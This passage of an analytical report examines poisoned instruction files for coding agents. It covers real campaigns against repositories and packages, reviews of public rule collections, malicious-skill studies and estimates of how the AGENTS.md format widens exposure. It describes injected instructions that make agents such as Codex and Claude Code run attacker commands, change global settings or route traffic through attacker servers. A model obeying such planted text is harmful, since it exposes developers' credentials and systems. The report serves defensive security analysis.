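Forever then ran its own tests, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious package. Codex ran that program in more than 90 per cent of attempts, and Claude Code followed a different file, written by Forever, about half of the time. The attack on Codex changed Codex's settings for the whole computer before installing the package. Every later session then ran the attacker's command, whichever project the developer opened, even if nobody had copied the instruction file's text into that project. Deleting the AGENTS.md file would not have undone the change to the settings.

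### Attacks on Microsoft's repositories and reports of seeded AGENTS.md files

Attackers who control a contributor's account can add a file without persuading a maintainer to accept it. According to Falcon Internet's blog, attackers in the Miasma campaign used such an account on 5 June 2026 to push commits to 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories. The commits planted files for coding agents, including one in Claude Code's settings folder. Some of the repositories belonged to Azure-Samples, where Microsoft publishes example code for its cloud service. People copy example projects to start their own, so a planted file there could spread the same way as one in a scaffold.

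Claude Code's settings can contain hooks, which run commands at set points regardless of the model's output. If Falcon Internet's account is accurate, the Microsoft case is therefore good evidence that attackers want to reach coding agents through repositories, but weaker evidence about poisoned written instructions.

The same campaign compromised 32 npm packages published under Red Hat's name, with between 80,000 and 117,000 downloads a week. Falcon Internet reports that these packages carried forged provenance signatures, which are meant to show where and how a package was built. If so, signing rule templates would not help much unless the tools that import them checked the signatures properly.

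In late October 2026, the security company JFrog reported that attackers had planted malicious AGENTS.md files in 42 repositories, according to Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026). The attackers padded some files to about 13 MB, apparently as decoys. The number of repositories is a poor measure of the harm, since one person with a script could create 42 in an afternoon. The count would matter much more if some were established projects with many users.

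Workloft's article groups JFrog's finding with two others as "three separate campaigns" in one week. One is a research paper about instructions that impersonate a trusted speaker. Another, GhostAction, used editor tasks and automated build tasks instead of instruction files. Only JFrog's finding adds a real case of attackers planting an AGENTS.md.

### How often the attacks succeeded

The table lists the cases involving instruction files or agent settings. It leaves out Google's skill file and Mitiga's other findings, for which the route to a victim is unclear.

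| Case | What was planted | How it reached the target | What is known about agents obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrapDoor packages, May 2026 | .cursorrules and CLAUDE.md | Through malicious packages | No confirmed case |
| TrapDoor pull requests, May 2026 | .cursorrules | Offered to six projects | No confirmed merge or obedience |
| Microsoft repositories, June 2026 | Claude Code settings, among other files | Through a compromised account | Unclear, and hooks would not need obedience |
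| Prompt-copying repository, reported August 2026 | .cursorrules and Copilot instructions | Part of a public repository | No confirmed number of victims |
| Forever Security's customer, October 2026 | AGENTS.md | Unknown | Forever says it stopped the agent before code ran |
| JFrog's 42 repositories, October 2026 | AGENTS.md | Part of the repositories | No confirmed number of victims |

These cases show that attackers consider instruction files worth the effort. They don't show how often the attacks succeed, because that would require knowing how many people received each file and how many of their agents carried out the instruction. Failed attacks may leave no trace, and successful ones may look like the agent's normal work. The packages and repositories that researchers find are also not a random sample of what attackers have planted.

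Attackers have other ways to reach the same developers. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* describes FakeGit, a campaign with about 7,600 malicious repositories, of which more than 1,400 posed as AI tools. The attackers copied real projects and gave the copies false signs of popularity, and both agents and people recommended the malware to users. The repositories recorded more than 14 million downloads, though not every download led to an infection. The known cases of planted instruction files are far smaller, and FakeGit shows that an attacker can mislead an agent with an ordinary project description.

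No confirmed case began with a poisoned template in a public collection of rules. The documented routes were packages, pull requests, a compromised account and ready-made repositories. The origin of the file in Forever's case is unknown, so it could have been a downloaded template, but no evidence suggests it was.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that attackers haven't poisoned these collections. Companies such as Socket scan package registries, but a developer who finds a poisoned line in CLAUDE.md may simply delete it. To trace the line to a collection, someone would have to find the same text in an earlier version of a template. That is possible for awesome-cursorrules, which keeps its history in Git, but much harder for a website that shows only the current text.

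## Audits of public collections of agent instructions

A poisoned template has to pass any checks a public collection makes before it can spread from there. Three of the best-known collections, awesome-cursorrules, cursor.directory and awesome-copilot (GitHub's collection of instructions and add-ons for Copilot), accept text from strangers. No academic study seems to have audited their rule templates for poisoned instructions, so the nearest measurements come from registries of skills, which contain similar text but often include programs too.

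### How awesome-cursorrules accepts and changes rules

Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a template to *Awesome Cursor Rules*. Its contribution steps are to copy the repository, add a folder named after the technology, put a .cursorrules file in it, list it in the README and open a pull request. The text must be original or properly credited, but the file that gives the credit is optional. The steps don't include a security check, so users depend on how carefully the maintainer reads each proposal.

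The maintainers' workload looked manageable when the repository was ten months old. SourcePulse's statistics page from that time, *awesome-cursorrules*, lists 13 pull requests in 30 days. However, maintainers often handle proposals in batches. The change log in *Configuration files that enhance Cursor AI editor experience* lists changes by at least four contributors on 24 June 2025, including a new rule for Kotlin and an edit titled only "Update .cursorrules". The log doesn't show how closely anyone read these changes.

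Git lets users look up who wrote a rule and how it has changed, but that information can disappear when another site republishes the rule. For example, mdskills, a directory of skills and rules, lists 189 entries under PatrickJS, the owner of awesome-cursorrules, although other people wrote some of the collection's rules. If a stranger's poisoned rule got into the repository, it could appear on mdskills under a well-known maintainer's name.

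### How cursor.directory has changed its review

The site used to take contributions as pull requests too. A copy of its older instructions on MCP Directory shows that each rule had a field for the contributor's name, web address and picture. Authors now submit entries through a form on the site and edit their own listings.

Msusu, in *Plugin updates, local overrides, and cursor.directory trust boundary. Documentation gaps*, asked Cursor in April 2026 whether it reviewed the entries on cursor.directory. Cursor replied that they did not go through the same review as its official marketplace and that the directory was "not a vetted, curated collection", though it would remove anything harmful. According to Cursor's *Marketplace security*, staff manually review every plugin (a bundle of add-ons such as rules and skills) in the official marketplace and every update. Cursor's documentation nevertheless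 directs users to cursor.directory for community plugins.

By July, Cursor was reviewing submissions to the directory in some form. In the forum thread *Pending Review* (2026), it told a plugin's developers that it had moved publishing to cursor.directory, that the directory was replacing the marketplace, and that review usually took up to two weeks. At the end of the month, Bellairs (2026), in *Cursor plugin submission*, was instead told that the directory was the home for community plugins and moved "a lot faster" than the curated marketplace. Neither reply explains what the reviewers look for.

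Cursor also runs an automated security scan. According to thread titles on its forum from November 2026, one scan was stuck after a failed run and another had been failing since 29 October because of an invalid key. It is unclear whether a listing stays online while its scan is broken, or whether Cursor has scanned the rules that were already on the site when it introduced the scan.

Cursor Directory shows users little about where a rule comes from. In May 2026, its main list showed each entry's name, description and a number, but no author or history. One member's profile contains only a join date and a description in which the member says their own rules are tested. The most popular entry is named Next.js, and the list doesn't show whether the framework's developers were involved.

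Reporting a problem may also take some effort. In *How to contact the Cursor Directory team?*, rsb could not find contact details on the site, and Cursor replied that the forum was as good a place as any. Someone who found a poisoned rule could post there or try the security address that Cursor provides for marketplace plugins.

### How awesome-copilot treats instructions and plugins

GitHub and Microsoft staff maintain awesome-copilot with volunteers, according to GitHub. When they launched it in July 2025, they hoped for about one contribution a week. By March 2026, Microsoft's *Awesome GitHub Copilot just got a website, and a learning hub* (2026) reported more than 600 items, including over 176 sets of instructions. That averages more than 15 new items a week, each of which takes some of the maintainers' time.

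GitHub's contribution rules are more explicit about security than those of awesome-cursorrules. GitHub rejects instructions that bypass security policies, exploit vulnerabilities or weaken a system's security. It also rejects generic advice that current models don't need, such as ordinary TypeScript guidance. The second rule is meant to avoid clutter, but it may also improve security, since developers copy general advice unchanged more often than any other part of a template.

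For a plain instruction file, GitHub describes an automatic check that the contributor has updated the collection's index, but no security scan. Maintainers then decide whether to merge the file. In the rules, GitHub also invites AI agents to put three robot emojis in a pull request's title so that maintainers can "fast track" it. GitHub doesn't explain whether this shortens the review or only the wait for it.

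Plugins stored in other people's repositories face a much stricter process:

1. The author submits a form that identifies a fixed version of the plugin.
2. Automated checks test the form, examine the plugin's files and try to install it.
3. A maintainer reviews the plugin and approves or rejects it.
4. After six months, a nightly program puts it on a list for another review, and a maintainer renews the listing, asks for changes or removes it.

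Some of this difference is justified, because the author of an outside plugin can change it without asking GitHub, whereas an instruction file in awesome-copilot changes only when a maintainer merges an edit. But if the maintainers missed a poisoned instruction file the first time, it would have no scheduled second review.

GitHub warns that the content comes from third-party developers and asks users to inspect it before installing. The website offers a preview, but users can easily skip it and install items in the editor with one click. The collection's security policy doesn't cover contributed instructions, and GitHub directs people to report problems with them as ordinary issues, which anyone can read. A report would therefore immediately alert both other users and the attacker.

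| | awesome-cursorrules | cursor.directory | awesome-copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people submit | Pull request | Form on the site | Pull request, or a form for outside plugins |
| Checks before publication | Maintainer decides | Review and security scan, criteria unclear | Index check and maintainer's decision for instructions, more for outside plugins |
| Who can change an entry | Maintainers, or anyone whose edit they merge | The entry's author | Maintainers, or anyone whose edit they merge |
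| Author and history | In Git | Not in the main list | In Git |
| Later review | None in the contribution steps | Cursor removes harmful entries | Every six months, for outside plugins only |

### What is known about the rule templates themselves

Sun and colleagues came closest to an audit of rule text when they examined .cursorrules files in GitHub projects. They divided a sample of the files into passages, labelled each by topic and looked for security smells, which are signs of possible security problems. About 1.5 per cent of the labelled passages were smells, such as passwords written directly into the file. They also counted contradictory instructions, such as those in a file that requires one naming style for components and later requires another.

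These are mistakes, not attacks, and the percentage is a share of passages, so it doesn't show how many files have a problem. The files also weren't a sample of any public collection. Only about 4.4 per cent of the passages gave security advice, so a typical template would contain little that might conflict with a poisoned line.

Liu et al. and Wang et al. both poisoned templates from awesome-cursorrules for their experiments, but neither group set out to check whether the collection already contained poisoned ones.

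For an audit, a small team could read all of the 189 entries that mdskills took from awesome-cursorrules and the 176 sets of instructions in awesome-copilot, 365 texts in total. The team could also search the Git histories of both repositories for poisoned lines that were later removed. For cursor.directory, it would probably need Cursor's help to see earlier versions.

### What researchers found in skill registries

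Studies of skills call a skill vulnerable if it has a weakness that someone else could exploit, and malicious if it is designed to do harm. The automatic reviewer at ClawHub, a public registry of skills, labelled *Cursor Cloud Agent* (2026) "suspicious" with high confidence. The reviewer found that the skill generally did what it promised but exposed the user's secret key to other programs on the computer. This is a serious weakness, but it is not evidence of a hostile author.

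The first large study of malicious skills, as summarised in *SKILLLITE* (2026), collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 (0.16 per cent) were malicious.

*MalSkills* (2026) reports a somewhat higher figure from about 150,000 skills in seven registries. An automatic tool flagged 620 of them. Two researchers independently examined each flagged skill, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 400 as malicious, or roughly 0.27 per cent of the whole set. The other 220, more than a third of those flagged, were false alarms.

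Both percentages are probably too low, because harmful skills that the first search missed never reached the confirmation stage. The count of 400 in *MalSkills* also rests on the researchers' own judgement. They had reported the skills to the registries, which had not yet confirmed them.

Of these 400 skills, 262 were in three registries that claim to run security checks. ClawHub uses its own moderation system along with VirusTotal, and Skills.sh uses tools from three security companies. The figure shows that many malicious skills get past such checks, but judging how well the checks work overall would require knowing how many skills they had stopped.

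*MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on a set of harmless and malicious skills, some of which the researchers had generated. One scanner, SkillScan-Security, found 84.0 per cent of the malicious skills, but 43.4 per cent of its warnings were about harmless ones. Another, Skill Security Scan, found 8.7 per cent of the malicious skills. A registry's statement that it scans its entries therefore means little unless it also publishes what share of attacks the scanner catches.

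*MalSkillBench* also examines 703 real malicious skills collected from ClawHub and finds that nearly all follow one pattern. It concludes that they came from a few large campaigns. A count of malicious entries can therefore greatly exaggerate the number of attackers, and it can change suddenly when one attacker uploads or loses a few hundred skills. Adding counts from different studies can also inflate the total, since the same skill may appear in more than one.

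### Which findings apply to plain-text templates

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) distinguishes attacks through a skill's scripts from attacks through the text of SKILL.md, the file that the agent reads. A rule template can't include a program, but it can contain written instructions to an agent, so text attacks would work much the same way in an AGENTS.md file.

Some real examples needed little or no code. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 131 confirmed malicious skills, 82 of which hid a harmful purpose behind an innocent one. One was presented as a tool for analysing shares. Its text directed the agent to send every request through a server chosen by the attacker, who could then read the user's queries and any access tokens sent with them. A template for a finance application could contain the same instruction, which would look like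 an ordinary network setting.

Of the 82 skills, 34 installed malicious software, making this the largest group. A template could also include an instruction to download and run a program, but the agent would have to follow it, and the developer's permission settings might prevent that. A skill's folder can already contain the program, so the agent may run it as a normal part of the task. The proportions of attack types in these studies therefore don't apply to templates.

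Skills and templates also differ in how they are installed. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill called project-init that made every later session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never called the skill again. A poisoned template doesn't need to arrange this, because the agent already loads its text in every session. But a developer who copies a template by hand can read the text, and cursor.directory doesn't push later changes to people who have already copied a rule.

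Anyone can submit to either kind of collection, but awesome-cursorrules and awesome-copilot are better protected than many skill registries. According to *Do Not Mention This to the User*, the registries it studied mostly find skills by automatically searching public repositories, so an attacker only has to publish a skill where the search will find it. In the two GitHub collections, a maintainer has to merge each new rule template.

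The registries' rate of malicious entries, 0.27 per cent, is a poor estimate for templates, but it helps show what an audit could detect. At that rate, the 176 sets of instructions in awesome-copilot would contain about 0.5 malicious ones on average (176 × 0.0027). An audit that found none would be reassuring about those files, but it would not show that attackers target templates less often than skills.

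Skills can also fetch instructions directly from a collection, instead of relying on copies that developers made earlier. Skills.sh publishes a security warning about a skill that downloads instruction files from awesome-copilot while it runs and uses them to decide what to recommend. A poisoned file merged there could influence agents that use this skill before any developer had copied the file. The warning describes this risk, but the scanner did not find a malicious instruction.

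### Stars, counts and rankings as signs of trust

Developers who know little about a template's author may choose it by its popularity. SourcePulse recorded 31,776 stars for awesome-cursorrules when the repository was ten months old. A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can add with one click, and it applies to the whole repository, so a newly merged template has the same star count as one that people have used for months. The stars also remain when someone changes a template, so users who starred a clean version appear to endorse a poisoned one.

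A popular collection is attractive to an attacker because one accepted pull request lets them benefit from its reputation. The attacker could also create a new collection and make it look popular. People sell GitHub stars in bulk, and the FakeGit campaign used false signs of popularity to promote malicious copies of real projects. No attacker is known to have faked a rule template's popularity, but the method would be the same.

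In May 2026, cursor.directory showed a number beside each entry, with no indication of whether it counted views, copies or something else. The site ranked entries by "what's trending", and an entry could rank well with a low number. A set of rules for Django, a Python web framework, ranked 27th with a count of 2, while the Next.js rules ranked 39th with a count of 36,000. The list did not include the ranking formula, but these positions suggest that a new entry can be shown to many developers before more than a handful have tried it.

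Even an accurate download count would mostly measure whether a template was useful or easy to find, and a poisoned template can be both. Someone choosing between two templates would learn more from the Git history, which shows when the text last changed and whether the person who changed it had contributed before.

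## Whether a common format widens the reach of one compromise

A poisoned line in AGENTS.md can affect the users of every agent that reads the file, so it can affect more people as more vendors support the format, even if the number of projects that contain it stays the same. But a common file name doesn't copy the line into other projects, and an agent that loads it may still ignore it.

### Four factors behind the total harm

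The harm that one poisoned instruction does in a project depends on four factors:

- whether the project receives the text
- the chance that an agent in use there loads it
- the chance that the agent obeys it after loading it
- the harm that the agent's permissions allow

The total is a sum over all projects:

total harm = Σ (received × chance of loading × chance of obeying × possible harm)

The formula multiplies the four values for each project, and Σ means that the results are added up. "Received" is 1 if the project contains the text and 0 if it doesn't. The projects in the following table are invented. Possible harm is 10 where the agent may run any command without asking and 1 where it has to ask first.

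| Project | Received | Chance of loading | Chance of obeying | Possible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |

The total is 5.5. Project B contains the poisoned text in AGENTS.md, but its developers use an agent that doesn't read that file. If the agent's vendor adds support for AGENTS.md, B's chance of loading the text rises from 0 to 1 and the total rises to 10.5, even though nobody has changed the project. Project D stays safe until somebody copies the text into it.

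A common format therefore directly affects the chance that an agent loads the poisoned text. It affects the number of projects that receive the text only indirectly, for example if developers copy more templates because the same file works with every agent. It doesn't change an agent's permissions or make any particular agent more likely to follow the text, though the agents it adds may be more or less likely to do so than those that already read the file.

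### How far projects have converged on AGENTS.md

In October 2026, Zarzycki's census of popular GitHub projects found 6,006 repositories with an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder. Of these, 2,566 had only AGENTS.md, 1,052 had only CLAUDE.md and 2,388 had both.

Most of the repositories with both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md use the same text for both. CLAUDE.md redirects to AGENTS.md in 1,540 of them, through a symbolic link, an import or a short pointer, and AGENTS.md redirects to CLAUDE.md in 182. Another 68 have identical copies or link both names to a third file. Only 598 have separate content in each file.

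Repositories increasingly start with AGENTS.md as their first instruction file. Among those that added their first file between January and August 2025, 73.7 per cent began with CLAUDE.md alone. From May to mid-October 2026, 17.1 per cent did, while 60.0 per cent began with AGENTS.md alone and the rest added both at once. These figures cover only files that still existed in October 2026, so they leave out projects that tried one format and deleted it.

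Developers have also moved existing instructions into AGENTS.md. In 396 repositories that started with CLAUDE.md, they later turned that file into a link or pointer to AGENTS.md, and in 337 of these CLAUDE.md had contained instructions. Two thirds of the conversions happened in the commit that created AGENTS.md, so the developers probably moved the old text across in one step. If CLAUDE.md had already contained a poisoned template, the move would have passed it on to every agent that reads AGENTS.md.

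The same development was at an earlier stage in February 2026. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,853 established repositories that had some configuration for coding agents that month. CLAUDE.md was still slightly more common, appearing in 1,187 repositories against 1,021 for AGENTS.md. But in 301 cases a CLAUDE.md already did little more than refer to AGENTS.md, and 493 repositories had an AGENTS.md and no configuration for any specific tool. The paper attributes the convergence on AGENTS.md to developers' own choices, since Claude Code, the most popular tool in the sample, did not yet support it.

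Projects have not fully converged on one format. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 repositories in which coding agents had submitted pull requests. AGENTS.md was the most common format overall, but Copilot's own instruction file was the most common among C# projects, at 53.4 per cent. Zarzycki found 646 popular repositories that used another format and had neither AGENTS.md nor CLAUDE.md in the top folder.

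### What changed when Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md

Anthropic added support for AGENTS.md to Claude Code on 18 September 2026. According to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code reads the file "in a project with no CLAUDE.md". On 23 September, Anthropic extended this support to customers who use the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, and to sessions with usage reporting turned off.

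According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does not load AGENTS.md by default if it finds CLAUDE.md, .claude/CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or any folder above it. A developer's personal CLAUDE.md for all projects does not stop AGENTS.md from loading, and neither does one that an organisation manages centrally. In an interactive session, Claude Code prints a line that names the AGENTS.md it has loaded.

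CLAUDE.local.md holds a developer's private notes and normally stays out of the shared repository, so two people working on the same project can load different instructions. If only one of them has this file, a poisoned line in AGENTS.md reaches only the other person by default.

Users can change the default so that Claude Code reads both files, only CLAUDE.md or only the organisation's managed instructions. Claude Code ignores this setting in a project's own settings files, so someone who controls a repository can't use it to make visitors load both files. They can still add a CLAUDE.md. In a project that relies on AGENTS.md, the new file replaces the existing guidance for Claude Code users, including any safety rules. A reviewer should therefore treat a pull request that adds a CLAUDE.md to such a project as a change to all of its instructions.

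Applying the old and new rules to Zarzycki's snapshot of 16 October gives an estimate of the new default's effect. Under the old rule, Claude Code would read a file from the top folder in the 3,440 repositories that have a CLAUDE.md (1,052 + 2,388). Under the new rule, it would also read one in the 2,566 that have only AGENTS.md, bringing the total to 6,006, an increase of about 75 per cent (2,566 ÷ 3,440).

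This slightly overstates the change. Zarzycki found 150 repositories with a .claude/CLAUDE.md, about 85 of which also had an AGENTS.md in the top folder. If none of these 85 had a CLAUDE.md in the top folder, Claude Code would still ignore AGENTS.md in all of them, and the increase would be about 72 per cent.

For an attacker who has changed an AGENTS.md, the more relevant number is how many of the 4,954 repositories with that file pass its text to Claude Code. Many did so before September because their CLAUDE.md linked to or imported AGENTS.md. The table is calculated from Zarzycki's counts.

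| Files in the top folder | Repositories | Did text in AGENTS.md reach Claude Code before 18 September? | Does it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only AGENTS.md | 2,566 | No | Yes |
| Both, connected by symbolic links | 812 | Yes | Yes |
| Both, and CLAUDE.md imports AGENTS.md | 872 | Yes | Yes |
| Both, and CLAUDE.md is a short pointer without an import | 140 | Only if the model opened AGENTS.md | Only if the model opens AGENTS.md |
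| Both, in other arrangements | 564 | Not automatically | Not automatically |

Under the old rule, the text of AGENTS.md reached Claude Code automatically in 1,684 repositories (812 + 872), or 34 per cent of those with the file. Under the new rule, it reaches Claude Code automatically in 4,250, or 86 per cent. By this measure, Claude Code users are about two and a half times as exposed to a poisoned AGENTS.md as they were before.

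The new default makes no difference for some well-known projects. QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, has a CLAUDE.md that contains a written instruction for Claude to read and follow AGENTS.md, along with a rule about how to credit the model in commits. Because this file exists, the new default doesn't apply, and the model still has to open AGENTS.md itself.

### Why these numbers count exposure and not victims

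None of the 2,566 additional repositories is known to contain a poisoned instruction. The census recorded which files were present, and nobody knows how many of these projects have developers who use Claude Code, or how many of those developers have a version that reads AGENTS.md.

An invented example shows how far apart exposure and harm can be. Suppose a poisoned line gets into 10 of the 2,566 repositories and someone uses Claude Code in half of those. If it obeys in 31 per cent of cases, the lowest rate that Wang and colleagues measured for it, the expected number of affected projects is

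10 × 0.5 × 0.31 = 1.55

The permissions in those one or two projects then determine whether the attacker gets a password or the agent only asks to run a strange command.

The census leaves out private company repositories. These may have converged more, because a company can tell all its teams to use AGENTS.md, or less, because a company that pays for a single agent does not need a common format.

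Even agents that support AGENTS.md don't all load the same text from it. Galstian (2026) explains in *AGENTS.md vs CLAUDE.md* that the specification leaves the method of combining AGENTS.md with files of other names up to each tool. For project instructions, the code editor Zed uses the first file it finds from an ordered list of names and ignores files in subfolders. Codex and Claude Code join the files from several folders, while the agent Cascade turns each file into a rule for the folder it is in. A poisoned AGENTS.md in a subfolder could therefore reach Codex users but not Zed users.

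Codex also accepts AGENTS.override.md, which Claude Code ignores. An attacker who wanted to reach as many agents as possible would use the plain AGENTS.md in the top folder, so reviewers should give that file the most attention.

### One edit for several agents

The simplest argument that a common format widens reach is that an attacker can affect users of several agents by changing one file. When each agent read only its own format, a poisoned .cursorrules file affected Cursor users but not colleagues who used Claude Code. A poisoned AGENTS.md file can affect both groups.

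How much this matters depends on how many projects have users of several agents. In Galster and colleagues' sample, 70.6 per cent of the repositories had configuration for one tool and 12.1 per cent had it for two or more. The remaining 17.3 per cent had only AGENTS.md, which doesn't show which tools are in use. In most projects with identifiable tools, then, one edit would reach users of only one agent. But contributors to an open-source project can use any agent without adding a configuration file for it, so the share of projects with users of several agents is probably higher than 12.1 per cent.

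A larger effect comes from different projects using different agents. An attacker who poisons a template doesn't know which agent each person who copies it will use, but doesn't need to if every agent reads AGENTS.md. In the invented table above, the total rose because of project B, where nobody used a second agent.

The common format explains only part of the wider reach of one compromise, because vendors also support their competitors' file names. Even without AGENTS.md, one edit to a CLAUDE.md file could reach users of Claude Code, Cursor and two Copilot products.

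### Templates that work with every agent

A common format could also increase the number of projects that receive a poisoned text. A template's author can publish one AGENTS.md instead of a version for each tool, and developers don't have to check whether it suits their agent. Tools that write instructions into projects, such as Next.js, can also put them in AGENTS.md, where most agents should find them.

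A common format removes only a small obstacle to spreading poisoned instructions, because most templates were already portable and renaming a file takes seconds. AWS's recommended rules, for example, work unchanged in three formats.

The available measurements don't show that a common format leads to more copying. Jiang and Nam counted many duplicated lines in Cursor rules, so developers were already copying a lot of text when the format belonged to a single product. Their count isn't comparable with Zarzycki's figure for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, so it's unknown whether copying has since increased or declined.

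Researchers could test the effect by comparing how much text the files in Zarzycki's census had in common before and after their projects adopted AGENTS.md, controlling for text that agents wrote.

In the 29 days before the release of 18 September, 60.8 per cent of projects adding their first instruction file chose AGENTS.md, and in the 29 days after it 68.6 per cent did. Zarzycki considers the increase a continuation of the existing trend and not evidence that the release had an effect. Developers may need more than four weeks to react.

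### The comparison with software monocultures

Security specialists had a similar argument about operating systems. In September 2003, a month after the Blaster worm infected Windows computers around the world, Dan Geer and six colleagues published *CyberInsecurity*. They argued that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, a term from farming for land planted with a single crop, where a disease that kills one plant can kill the whole harvest. Similarly, an attack that works on one Windows computer can work on most of the world's computers, so they called for a greater variety of operating systems.

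David Aucsmith of Microsoft replied later that year that monocultures are hard to find in practice. Two computers with the same operating system may have different versions, settings and programs, so an attack on one can fail on the other. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that the usual warning was too simple and that a common product was a sensible choice if each installation automatically varied the details attackers rely on, such as where a program keeps its data in memory.

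Both replies raise the question of what the supposedly identical systems share. Windows computers run much of the same code, so a flaw in that code exists on all of them, whereas repositories with an AGENTS.md share a file name but most of the text in that file differs from one repository to the next. A poisoned line in the behavioural guidelines that 32 of Zarzycki's projects share would not reach the other projects.

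The attack also spreads differently. Blaster travelled over the network from one vulnerable computer to the next without anyone having to copy it, whereas a line in AGENTS.md normally stays where it is until a person or a tool puts it into another project.

The comparison fits the agents better than the files. A few companies supply the agents that read instruction files in thousands of projects, and these agents all receive the text in much the same way, as guidance from the project's own team. If one wording works on most of them, they share a weakness even though different companies built them. The text that Wang and colleagues optimised on a substitute agent also worked on commercial products, which is some evidence of a shared weakness.

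The variety among agents still provides some protection, because the attack's success rate in that experiment differed widely between them. But it provides less than the number of vendors suggests, since several products let users choose the same model. AGENTS.md makes this existing weakness easier to exploit by giving the attacker one place to put the text.

### Whether attackers need a common format

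Attackers can also plant several files at once. The TrapDoor packages wrote both .cursorrules and CLAUDE.md files, and adding an AGENTS.md would have taken one more line of code. A common format saves almost no work for an attacker who can already write to a developer's disk or push commits to a repository.

In the sum over projects, such an attacker could already make the chance of loading high for every agent. Claude Code's support for AGENTS.md then adds nothing to that sum, because the attacker would have included a CLAUDE.md anyway.

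This argument doesn't apply equally to all attacks. When a developer pastes text from a public collection, the developer decides which file it goes into. The attacker can't add a second file, so the attack's reach depends on how many agents read that one. Pull requests fall in between. A contributor can propose separate instruction files for five agents, but a maintainer is more likely to question those than a single AGENTS.md, which many projects now have.

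A common format is thus most useful to attackers who rely on other people to copy or accept their text. Such attacks also have the least evidence of real use, since no confirmed attack has begun with a poisoned template in a public collection.

### Why more loading does not bring an equal increase in harm

Agents differ in how often they follow poisoned instructions, so the number of successful attacks doesn't rise in proportion to the number of agents that load the text. The lowest success rates that Wang and colleagues measured were 69 per cent for Cursor and 31 per cent for Claude Code. If a poisoned AGENTS.md were in 100 projects whose developers use Cursor and 100 whose developers use Claude Code, attacks at those rates would succeed in about 69 of the Cursor projects and 31 of the Claude Code projects.

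| Agents that read AGENTS.md | Projects where an agent loads the text | Projects where an agent obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 100 | 69 |
| Cursor and Claude Code | 200 | 100 |

The number of projects in which an agent loads the text doubles, while the number in which an agent obeys it rises by 45 per cent. The second number rises less because the last vendor to adopt the format happened to be the one whose agent resisted best in that experiment. If that agent had been the more obedient of the two, the number of projects in which an agent obeys the text would have more than doubled.

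Differences between agents help less when people use several of them in the same project. If the two agents' results are independent, the chance that at least one obeys is

1 − (1 − 0.69) × (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.79

This is higher than for either agent alone. If an attack needs to succeed only once, adding a resistant agent to a project doesn't offset a vulnerable one already there.

### Whether one file is easier to review than five

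A common format may also improve security. A team that keeps all its instructions in AGENTS.md has less text to check, and deleting a poisoned line once protects the users of every agent. A team with a separate file for each agent may clean one and forget another.

Many projects still have several files to check. Shanto and colleagues report that 42.2 per cent of the more popular repositories with instruction files had more than one format, compared with 21.6 per cent of the less popular ones. These percentages imply that about 194 repositories had more than one format, but the study lists 231 with both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or based on a different set of repositories. Shanto and colleagues also did not establish whether one file merely points to the other. In Zarzycki's census, which does not count links and pointers as separate texts, only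 598 of the 2,388 repositories with both files had two texts to review.

When the texts are separate, they are hard to compare. Shanto and colleagues found that an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md in the same repository usually covered nearly the same topics, but fewer than a third of their headings matched. A reviewer therefore can't find a missing section just by comparing the two files side by side.

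Shanto and colleagues then examined 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different files in the same repository:

| Relationship between the two sections | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same guidance in different words | 126 | 32.6% |
| Different guidance that an agent can follow together | 198 | 51.3% |
| Guidance that would make agents behave differently | 62 | 16.1% |

Dawarich, a location-history application, is one of the projects whose instruction files differ. Its AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while its CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Someone who saw a poisoned instruction to use an unfamiliar package in only one of the two files could easily mistake it for another such difference.

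The 16.1 per cent figure probably overstates how often files disagree about the same work, because only 48.2 per cent of the pairs applied to the same part of the project, and different components can have good reasons for different rules. Still, if even a few per cent of ordinary sections differ, a difference is a weak sign of an attack.

A single file also helps only if somebody reads it, and there is little evidence that colleagues check each other's instructions. Shanto and colleagues found that 40.4 per cent of the files whose histories they could follow had only one recorded change, and the typical file had one author. For AGENTS.md, the most active contributor made 96 per cent of the changes on average. These histories don't show who read a change before it was merged, so a file with one author may still have had a careful reviewer.

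A single file therefore helps most clearly after someone has discovered a poisoned line. Before that, it gives people less to read but doesn't make them more likely to read it. It also removes a small safeguard, because a poisoned line in one of several separate files doesn't affect users of the other agents, and one of those users might notice that a colleague's agent is behaving strangely.

### What the format provides for checking origin and trust

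The AGENTS.md format has no security features of its own, so it gives an agent no way to tell whether a maintainer wrote the text, a developer pasted it or a malicious package created it. The rule that the closest file takes precedence can also help an attacker, since a poisoned file in a subfolder can override careful instructions in the top folder.

In its founding announcement, the Agentic AI Foundation, the organisation behind the format, promises neutral and open governance, and OpenAI's Nick Cooper hopes that shared practices will make agent development "more predictable, interoperable, and safe". The announcement doesn't describe a way to sign instruction files or verify their origin. The foundation has no connection to individual files, so it can't withdraw a poisoned one, but an attacker who broke into its systems also couldn't change the AGENTS.md in anyone's project.

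*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that these files have no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed the rules. Developers also have no standard way to check, so if a poisoned line makes an agent disregard a safety rule, the team may not notice unless a separate check catches the result.

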